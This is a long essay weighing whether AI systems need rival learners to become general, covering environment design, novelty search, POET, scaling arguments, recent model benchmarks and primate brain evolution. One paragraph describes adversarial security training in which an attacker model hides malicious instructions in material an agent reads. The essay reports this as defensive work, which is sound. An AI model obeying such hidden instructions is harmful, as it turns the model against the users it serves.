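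A rival can still provide evidence that a level is solvable when the student's own record cannot. If the student has never solved a level, its best score there is as low as its expected score, so the level looks worthless. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that current estimates of regret do fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. They improve the estimate and give the level generator more frequent feedback, an approach that consistently outperformed existing methods.

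Other researchers have kept rival models and tried to improve them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tries to make PAIRED perform as well as newer methods that select and mutate random levels. *It Takes Four to Tango* adds a second teacher, in a game that balances cooperation and competition, and reports better generalisation to unfamiliar goals than other methods. So competition may well help in environment design without being necessary.

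### Evolution without a contest

Evolution looks like a harder case for this view, because most people think of natural selection as a contest. Evolutionary algorithms usually work that way too. They rank programs by fitness, a score for progress towards a goal, and let the best ones reproduce. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal. Their method, novelty search, scores a program x by how unusual its behaviour is:

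ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over its k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

Novelty search scores a program by how much its behaviour differs from that of the most similar programs in the current population and an archive of earlier novelties. In one test, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the goal. When programs were scored by how close the robot got to the goal, evolution got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search compared only where the robots finished and solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

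The researchers then removed two of the maze's outer walls, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, while fitness-based search succeeded in 2. As with the television that keeps changing channel, the robots could always find something new, in this case by wandering off in a new direction outside the maze, without learning anything about the inside.

Novelty search removes competition over performance but still ranks individuals, since a robot reproduces by being more unusual than others. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, replace the ranking with a minimal criterion. Any individual that passes a threshold may reproduce, regardless of how it compares with others that pass. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so judging individuals against one another may cut off a promising line.

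"Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria" (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions, and competition is not among them. Individuals must pass a threshold before they can reproduce, and it must be demanding enough to rule out trivial behaviour. New individuals must create new ways of passing it. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world, and there must be no built-in limit on how complex they can become.

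Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in a simulated world called Chromaria. Coloured creatures start at the centre and search for a place to plant themselves, which they can do only where the colours they sense closely match their own. At first, only the coloured borders are suitable. Each creature that plants itself becomes a new patch of colour that later creatures can match. It also joins a queue in which every member gets a turn to reproduce. In ordinary runs, the creatures spread out and diversified. When the researchers prevented them from sensing one another, evolution stagnated. The variance of the creatures' positions, a measure of how much their paths differed, was 380 instead of 1,273 in one version of the world and 625 instead of 1,579 in another.

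This result complicates both sides' arguments. Diversity grew without competition, but not when planted creatures were hidden, which fits Leibo and colleagues' idea that organisms form part of one another's environment. However, planted creatures were Chromaria's only source of new places to plant, so hiding them removed every new opportunity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether opportunities have to come from other creatures or could come from a program. The minimal criterion also needs to be set carefully, because Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that its strictness affects whether a population diversifies in an orderly way.

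In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) applied the same principle to tasks by evolving mazes alongside the programs that solve them. A program could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one program solved it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and programs that solved them. But nothing encouraged a program to get better at a maze it had already solved, and the method discarded any maze that no current program could solve, even if one could soon have learned to.

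### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, dealt with both shortcomings. POET maintains up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The first course is flat ground. The algorithm then does three things over and over:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering those whose walkers are doing well, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps. It keeps a new course only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial.
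2. It trains every walker on its own course.
3. It periodically tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

New walkers were trained directly on three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, but they solved none of them. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230, and the best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Training on a series of steadily harder courses worked for some of the easier targets, but fell well short of the difficult ones with the same computing budget.

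Those comparisons favour POET because the targets came from its own successes. A fairer test compares POET with a version that cannot copy walkers between courses, and that version solved none of the courses in the hardest category. One walker's history suggests why copying helps. It had learned to cross flat ground in a kneeling shuffle, and kept shuffling despite further training. The algorithm moved a copy to a course with stumps, where the copy had to learn to stand up and jump. The algorithm then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the shuffle.

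POET's challenges come from random changes to the terrain, and its walkers never meet, so to that extent it supports the view that new tasks don't require rivals. But a walker is replaced when another does better on its course, and the loser's parameters are discarded. This is competitive selection among models, though it helps solve the challenges rather than create them. The test without copying between courses also doesn't show whether the benefit came from sharing skills or from discarding weaker walkers.

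Wang and colleagues consider changing terrain essential because, they argue, no amount of coevolution on a fixed task such as Go will produce an intelligence that can write poetry and invent mathematics. Their experiments with POET have not shown that changing terrain will produce one. POET's walkers are specialists, and the team measured how difficult their courses became, not how well one walker coped with unfamiliar courses.

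### When the generator runs out

A generator can vary only the features its designers let it vary. POET's terrains are built from a handful of adjustable features, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to plateau once its walkers can cross every terrain those features allow. They see the same limit in AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible task variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up to POET, still treats the unlimited invention of challenges as an open research question. So people still face a version of the "problem problem", because they have to design ever richer generators instead of every task.

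One way to create endless new tasks without rivalry is to have models trained on human data generate them, because these models have learned a lot about what people find interesting. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent, built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model, that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. In an unfamiliar environment, one model sets tasks, another scores the agent's attempts, and the agent learns new skills from this experience. It has also improved itself in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, a world model that generates interactive scenes from a text description or an image.

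The agent has no rival in this loop. But SIMA 2 started from a pretrained Gemini model, and most of its training data by volume was recordings of human play. Its broad abilities therefore depend heavily on fixed data. The result shows that generated tasks can improve an agent already trained on such data, but not that they could replace the data.

*GenEnv* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. A second language model simulates the environment and matches the difficulty of its tasks to the agent's ability, and the two develop together. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, favouring those the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This requires tasks with a clear success or failure, but it doesn't require knowing the best achievable score or training a second student.

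These generators may eventually run out of new kinds of task. If an observer who has modelled a language model's training data eventually stops being surprised by its output, the tasks it sets should stop being surprising too, at least while the model is unchanged and receives nothing new from outside. *GenEnv* partly avoids this because its simulator changes along with the agent. Hughes and colleagues look to the scientific method for a more lasting source of novelty. They want systems that form hypotheses and test them against outside evidence, which can be new to both the model that sets the tasks and the one that learns from them.

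## The case that large data and fixed tasks are enough

Task generators such as the one that trained SIMA 2 rely on language models that have already learned a great deal from fixed data. This data may therefore account for most of a system's ability to generalise, and a general system may not need competing models or an endless supply of new tasks.

### What predicting text requires

The argument from scale starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be only part of a word). If p is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the actual word xₜ at position t, the training loss is

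L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over every position in every text.

Much of the early fall in a language model's loss comes from learning grammar and stock phrases, but reducing it further takes other skills. Suppose a web page contains "347 × 28 =" and the answer comes next. A model that can predict only that a four-digit number will follow has to spread its probability over 9,000 candidates, which gives a loss of about 9.1 if we treat the answer as one token. A model that can multiply has a loss close to zero. There are too many possible sums to memorise, so the way to keep lowering the loss is to learn multiplication. Predicting the output of a computer program takes some ability to follow the program, and predicting the last line of a proof takes some understanding of the proof. If the text is varied enough, the single task of predicting it requires a very wide range of skills.

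This partly answers the worry that a model will eventually have nothing left to learn from a fixed task. Predictions of human text can only improve up to a limit, because even a perfect reader could not predict everything people write, but a model might become general long before it reached that limit.

A weakness in this argument is that the loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes. A perfect predictor of amateur chess games would predict amateur moves. It might be able to find better moves, but the loss doesn't reward it for playing them.

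### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a different reason for thinking that a single objective could produce general intelligence. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...". A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the place. The reward can be almost arbitrary. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company. The agent needs these abilities because the world is complex, so nobody has to design a separate task for each one.

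They explain generalisation in the same way. An animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, be injured or live through a drought. To eat, it has to apply past experience to these new situations, even though its life isn't divided into labelled tasks.

This account treats other agents as part of the environment. They may adapt to what an agent does, but objects can respond to its actions too, as when a jammed door opens only after several attempts. In a world with animals or people in it, an agent that can anticipate and influence them will earn more reward, so it will learn social skills, including bluffing. Game theorists often look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Silver and colleagues think maximising reward can do better, because it lets an agent take advantage of other players' mistakes. They accept that friends, foes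 and teachers shape which abilities an agent acquires, but they expect some form of intelligence to emerge whatever the details.

The hypothesis does not specify what makes a world rich enough. The squirrel lives among other animals that would steal its nuts, and AlphaZero, the paper's main example from AI, learned by playing against itself. The lone Go player in Leibo and colleagues' example also maximises reward, but learns only to line the edge of the board. Someone who thinks rivals are necessary could therefore accept the whole hypothesis and add that only other learners can make a world rich enough.

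TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that their paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a little harsh, since the paper cites programs that learned Go, Atari games and robotic grasping from reward. But those successes are narrow, and Silver and colleagues call the step from these to general intelligence a conjecture. They also do not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn.

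Their argument supports the view that models need not compete, but they also reject the idea that a large dataset is enough. They argue that learning from recorded data can solve only problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. For example, a huge collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

### Engineers in place of evolution

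Evolution produced human intelligence by selection, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that AI developers won't have to do something similar. He distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. In nature, the outer algorithm was natural selection and the inner one was the brain. The analogy he rejects has three parts: an automated search finds the inner algorithm, most of the design comes from the search, and the inner algorithm is an AGI without further help from the search. He expects at least one of these to be missing from the way AGI is developed.

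Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome with the source code of a learning program. Learning during a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who write the code.

His first reason is precedent. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft instead of evolving them, and researchers wrote the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He also thinks automated search suits programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier that can label thousands of pictures a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

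That makes searching for them very slow. Testing one candidate would mean letting it build a common-sense understanding of the world from nothing, which Byrnes guesses would take at least weeks and perhaps more than a year. A few dozen such trials might be enough to tune some settings, but they couldn't provide enough information to design a learning algorithm that the programmers had never thought of.

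Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that an evolutionary search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that people had written almost all of that program. The search had chosen a single formula, which he estimated contained at most 104 bits of information, from a family the researchers had deliberately made broad enough to include known methods.

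The other objection concerned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had programmed that ability, so an automated search had in a sense produced a learning algorithm. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning could go on indefinitely, partly because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. That limit has since loosened. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during long programming sessions and search earlier text that no longer fits within the limit.

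Even if Byrnes is wrong about who will design the learning algorithm, it does not follow that models must compete. Gradient descent, the search that produced GPT-3's abilities, repeatedly adjusts the parameters of one network, without comparing or discarding rival networks.

Byrnes's argument also does not address part of the case for rivals. Leibo and colleagues want other learners as a source of problems, and people wrote the learning algorithm for their Malthusian islands. Byrnes comes closest to their concern when he discusses culture. He says early humans had no reason to share ideas unless others listened, or to listen unless others shared. AI developers don't have this problem because they can give a model an existing culture. But he does not think scale alone is enough. He expects an AGI to keep learning while it works, as people do, and doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would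 become one.

### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues forecast that gains from scaling up training on passive data alone would "soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach superhuman intelligence. They expected a shortage of high-quality text and images. They also argued that discovery is a skill learned through experience, because a discoverer has to keep adapting to what it has already found and to what its audience already knows. They suggested reinforcement learning, self-improvement, generated tasks and evolutionary algorithms as overlapping ways forward.

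Language models have become much better since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. The answers were unpublished and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem concerned a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. Solvers were expected to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The AI agents received the question without hints.

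| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. The graders first marked several of them wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained errors and the model had been right. With web search, the model failed only one problem, which no agent solved. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

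Taking away web search made little difference to the agents' scores, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, so gaps of a few problems may be chance. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. They also doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. The models' breadth seems to come largely from the text they were trained on, which is good evidence for the argument from scale.

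But the researchers describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Such problems test generalisation to new cases more than to new kinds of task. A physicist also has to decide what to calculate, and agents are less good at this in the researchers' experience, though they could not quantify it. Agents rarely switch to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. When asked to propose problems, they dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. As of October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

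ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how a model handles unfamiliar situations, because it places the model in interactive environments that the model has to work out for itself. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI changed two settings for the run, but says the changes did not specifically target the test.

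Mathematics provides the clearest case of a model helping to find something that was in nobody's dataset. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

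### How the developers trained these models

These results support the argument from scale only if scale produced them, and the companies disclose only part of how they trained their models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the most detailed list of training data, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text as well as images, audio and video. The sources include web pages, material from partner organisations, users' conversations with ChatGPT, and examples of professional work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced people.

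OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce synthetic data for training, and says that more specialised models may have generated examples for reasoning and coding. It is unclear from the summary whether these models adjusted their examples to the learner's progress. If they did, the data would not count as fixed.

Training used reinforcement learning as well as passive data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn to reason this way, by trying different strategies and learning to recognise their mistakes. The announcement credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate their effects.

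Hughes and colleagues predicted a plateau for passive data *alone*. OpenAI combined such data with reinforcement learning, which was first on Hughes and colleagues' list of ways forward, so their forecast has not been properly tested. Anyone who expected language models in general to stall was wrong, but we cannot infer from GPT-6 Astra how far pretraining would have gone without reinforcement learning.

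The results are easier to reconcile with the idea that fixed *tasks* are enough. A model that practises on an unchanging set of problems learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. This kind of reinforcement learning goes beyond passive data but still counts as fixed-task training. If OpenAI's problems stayed the same throughout, Astra would be strong evidence for this view. If a program kept generating harder ones, Astra would support the researchers who want endless new tasks. The disclosures are compatible with either possibility.

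OpenAI did train Astra against a rival model, GPT-Red, in one area. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that tries to mislead other models with malicious instructions, for instance by hiding them in material that an agent reads while it works. With this training, Astra's rate of resisting hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In separate tests with prompts designed to extract harmful help, Astra also did well against attackers that had not contributed to its training. Here, competition between models produced skill that carried over to new opponents. But OpenAI presents this as security training and does not connect it with Astra's results in physics or mathematics.

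The data summary does not mention self-play. That is weak evidence that OpenAI did not use it, because the form covers data sources, not training methods. Anthropic's list of data for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same limitation, so it cannot show which part of the training enables a model to contribute to a proof.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an outsider, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That would fit training with verifiable rewards, which needs a checker but no opponent. But Yudkowsky is predicting what the methods can do, not describing them.

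Public evidence suggests that models have learned to do a very wide range of tasks without competing against each other, except in security training. This counts against the claim that such competition is necessary in practice, though undisclosed self-play could weaken the conclusion.

### Whether the models inherited their competition

Those who think learners need rivals reply that the text used to train these models came from people who had competed and cooperated for thousands of years. Physicists race to publish and look for errors in one another's papers, and the theories in today's textbooks are the ones that survived. When GPT-6 Astra reproduces a formula from memory, it benefits from that selection. Byrnes says developers can rely on ready-made culture, but Leibo and colleagues think rivalry and cooperation helped create that culture. On this account, pretraining copies the results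 of competition, so its success does not show that intelligence could have arisen without competition.

Human rivalry did help produce the text that models learn from, as the objection says, but this does not show that models must compete with one another. A student can learn calculus from a textbook without repeating the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over who invented it. If a model can likewise learn from text what human rivalry produced, its developers can teach it the same things without making models compete.

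This answer is strong for skills that people already have and have written about, but weaker for discoveries, because a model that goes beyond existing text needs some other way to tell good ideas from bad ones. A rival that looks for mistakes could provide this, but so could methods that involve no competition. Lean could check every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and experiments can do a similar job in the sciences.

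Some judgements have no such checker. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists share a rough understanding of which problems are interesting, and that current agents do not seem to have the same taste. This taste may develop only among researchers who argue with one another, in which case models might need a community of their own. Or models could perhaps learn it from a fuller record of how physicists choose their problems. The physics results do not show which explanation is right.

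Language models also cannot show whether general intelligence could have arisen without any rivalry in its history, because they are all trained on human text. Testing that would require a system that learns without human data or opponents. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it played against itself. The Atari agents that Silver and colleagues cite come closer because they learned from game scores, but they acquired only the abilities that each game required.

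## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Human intelligence is the only known general intelligence that arose without a designer. Natural selection produced it, and our ancestors had many rivals, so it is the main evidence from nature for the view that learners need competition. The strength of this evidence depends on whether rivalry made our ancestors intelligent, and on how much we can infer from a single case.

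### The social intelligence hypothesis

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in a laboratory when their lives in the wild seem to require little reasoning. This puzzled him because natural selection should not maintain an ability that animals have no use for. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains mostly ate, slept and played. Chimpanzees catch termites by poking sticks into the mound, but they learn to do it by trial and error or by copying others.

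Humphrey argued that primates use their intelligence on one another. Robinson Crusoe had to find food and shelter alone on his island, but Humphrey thought his life became truly difficult when Man Friday arrived. He compared social life to chess, because a monkey that wants to change another's behaviour has to consider several possible responses, plan for each, and change tactics when the other does.

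This leads to an arms race, because an animal's opponents belong to its own breeding population. If animals that outwit others leave more offspring, the genes that help them outwit others will spread. The average opponent then becomes cleverer, so an animal in the next generation has to be cleverer still to gain the same advantage. Humphrey called this a "ratchet". He expected it to stop eventually, most likely when social disputes took up too much time.

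The ratchet is effectively an autocurriculum. But Humphrey thought intelligence did more than help animals defeat rivals. He proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together". The young learn how to find food from older members of the group, so an animal that damages the group also harms itself.

Later researchers developed both sides of the idea. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* drew attention to manipulation and alliances. In the 1990s, Robin Dunbar found that primates in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is involved in learning and memory. The theory that social complexity drove the growth of primate brains became known as the social brain hypothesis.

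### Diet and social life in primates

DeCasien (2017), in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, recalls conflicting evidence about how mating systems relate to brain size. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another in species where both sexes have several mates. Both findings were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, but the studies had compared different species.

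DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with a much larger sample. They tested diet, group size, and social and mating systems, controlling for body size and for shared ancestry, because closely related species inherit much of their brain size from a common ancestor and so are not independent cases. Of these, only diet predicted brain size. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because it takes more intelligence to find scattered fruit that ripens at different times and to get through its often tough skin. But fruit is also a richer food, so it may simply have provided the energy for a large brain.

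Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected to the standard statistical method because it assumes that a species adapts instantly when its way of life changes. They instead modelled brain size as moving gradually towards an optimum. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size left after allowing for body size. Brains tended to grow when social systems became more complex and to shrink when a species started eating leaves, possibly because a leaf-eater's large gut uses energy the brain would need. Doubling group size, Dunbar's original measure, would reduce brain size by only 2.7% over the 73 million years of the family tree.

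Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Which pressures matter may also differ between parts of the brain. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024), the distance a species travels each day, a measure of how hard it has to work for food, predicted the size of the whole brain and of both prefrontal regions. Population density, a measure of social challenge, had about as strong an effect as distance on one region but no significant effect on the other.

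These studies make it likely that both food and social life influenced primate brains. But none isolates the effect of rivalry, because a larger or more complex group provides more allies and teachers as well as more opponents. They also don't establish what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. They add that the causes may differ between lineages, and that humans are effectively a single data point.

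### Simulating the growth of the human brain

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) therefore models the process. Each simulated female divides her energy at every age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, and this division evolves. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn skills that bring in more. The researchers set the energy needed to maintain the brain from measurements, then varied the mix of challenges the females face. The mix that came closest to an adult woman's brain and body mass, about 1.3 kg and 50 kg, was as follows.

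| Challenge | Share in the best fit | Effect on brain size of having more of it |
|---|---|---|
| One female against nature | 60% | Larger |
| Two females against nature | 30% | Smaller |
| Two females against two others | 10% | Usually smaller |
| One female against another | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays |

Each percentage is one type of challenge's share of all the challenges faced, not its contribution to a large brain. Cooperative challenges make up 30% of the total, yet they make brains smaller, because a female can rely on her partner's skills and put less into her own.

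In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the study, McElreath (2018) explains why rivalry has so little effect. Rivals improve in response to a forager's skill, while nature does not. A simple formula, not taken from the model, shows the difference. Suppose a female with skill s gets a meal with probability s/(s + d), where d is the difficulty. If d is fixed at 1, doubling her skill from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If d is a rival's skill and both females double theirs from 1 to 2, the probability stays at 1/2, and both now have a brain that needs more energy.

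Arms races occurred in the model, but they did not lead to stable, large brains. Brain size rose and fell in cycles, or females stopped investing in brains and reproduced early instead. Competition between individuals could produce large brains under some conditions, but the bodies were smaller than human ones.

This is good evidence against the assumption that an arms race must keep raising intelligence, because the energy a brain needs can stop the increase. It is weaker evidence about what happened in human evolution. McElreath notes that some results are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success. The model's females compete only for energy, whereas Humphrey also had competition for mates in mind. The model also predicts brain size, not how general the brain's abilities are.

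A newer version of the model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), follows changes over evolutionary time and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species, from australopithecines to modern humans. Selection favours more ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, and the brain grows as a by-product because its size becomes genetically correlated with the number of follicles late in development. The assumptions partly guarantee this result, since the brain has no direct effect on survival or fertility in the model. But the simulation still shows how a valuable ability could evolve without direct selection for it.

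### Learning from other people

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains appeared only when learning had weakly diminishing returns, so that young females kept gaining a good deal from each new skill. The researchers suggest that culture may have made this possible. Children can keep learning from the skilled adults around them, but might soon run out of useful things to learn if they had to discover everything alone.

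The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which McElreath describes as a combination of the ecological and social views, holds that large brains were useful because people learned from one another how to cope with their environment. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, argue that culture drove both larger brains and greater sociality. If they are right, brain size and social life could be linked without rivalry being the cause.

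Humphrey also thought of society as a school but drew the opposite conclusion about intelligence. He argued that animals that can copy a technique have less need to be inventive, so chimpanzees with a rich tool tradition may need less ingenuity than the baboons nearby. Both views could be right if a few fixed techniques reduce the need for intelligence, while a growing stock of techniques rewards those who can learn more.

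In the cultural account, other people matter mainly as teachers. Competition may still have helped to create what they taught. In Leibo and colleagues' cumulative-culture loop, for example, competition for resources prompts inventions. González-Forero and Gardner did not simulate culture, so their model does not test the cultural account.

### Evolvability without adaptation

Some researchers question whether evolution's creativity depends on competition. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) asked whether evolvability, which they define as an organism's capacity to produce heritable variation, could increase without any pressure to adapt. Most explanations for its apparent increase over the history of life rely on selection pressure.

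Their simplest simulation has 40,000 organisms on a grid of niches, or ways of life. An organism's evolvability is the probability that a mutation moves it to a neighbouring niche. All the organisms start in the central niche with an evolvability of 0.05, which occasionally changes at random. No organism has an advantage over another. After 3,000 generations, the average evolvability across the population has not changed, but the average across niches has risen because more evolvable organisms spread further.

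A small example shows how the two averages can differ. Suppose eight organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 remain in the central niche, and two with 0.09 have each reached a niche of their own. Average evolvability is still 0.05 across organisms, but about 0.07 across niches. Someone who sampled one organism from each niche would wrongly conclude that evolvability had increased.

In a second simulation, the increase in evolvability is real. The simulation starts with one organism, and every organism has two offspring. Each niche holds only five organisms, and once it is full, the program discards new arrivals, however fit they are. More evolvable organisms are more likely to reach empty niches, where they have room to multiply, so they become more common. The researchers found the same pattern in neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze, where a robot's niche was its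 final position.

The second simulation removes the need to outcompete neighbours but keeps selection in the broad sense. Some variants still multiply at the expense of others because they reach empty space, and Lehman and Stanley say this growth indirectly rewards evolvability. The effect also depends on unfilled niches, and they would expect no increase in evolvability if every niche were full from the start.

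The result does not rule out selection producing evolvability. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily, which let it switch back and forth quickly. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that self-replicating computer programs became more evolvable in more than one way.

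Evolvability is also very different from intelligence. A robot's network counts as evolvable if its mutated copies end up in many different parts of the maze, even if none can solve it. Lehman and Stanley's result weakens the claim that evolution needs competition to generate variety, but it does not show that variety alone would produce a mind that can reason about unfamiliar problems.

### What a single success can prove

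Even if rivalry did drive human intelligence, this would show that competition can be part of a route to general intelligence, not that every route requires it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make a similar point about evolution as a whole in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, where they say it need not be the only way or the easiest way for engineers to create intelligence. Byrnes's argument that people will write the learning algorithms themselves is one reason to expect a different route.

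Human evolution is not safe evidence that competing organisms tend to become intelligent if they have enough time. Shulman and Bostrom explain that an observation selection effect biases this evidence, because observers can exist only in certain places. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, all evolved beings who ask the question will live on a planet where it evolved.

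Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, which cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

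If we apply the self-sampling assumption to evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

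They therefore look for evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning and tool use separately from humans. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Observers like us could exist even if none of these animals had become clever, so their abilities suggest that this much intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. But no other living species has reached a human level, and octopus brains may work in a way that evolution could not develop that far.

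If intelligence required a long series of very improbable steps, the planets where it evolved would usually produce it near the end of their habitable period. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If there were seven such steps, only 21% of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence is not exceedingly hard to evolve.

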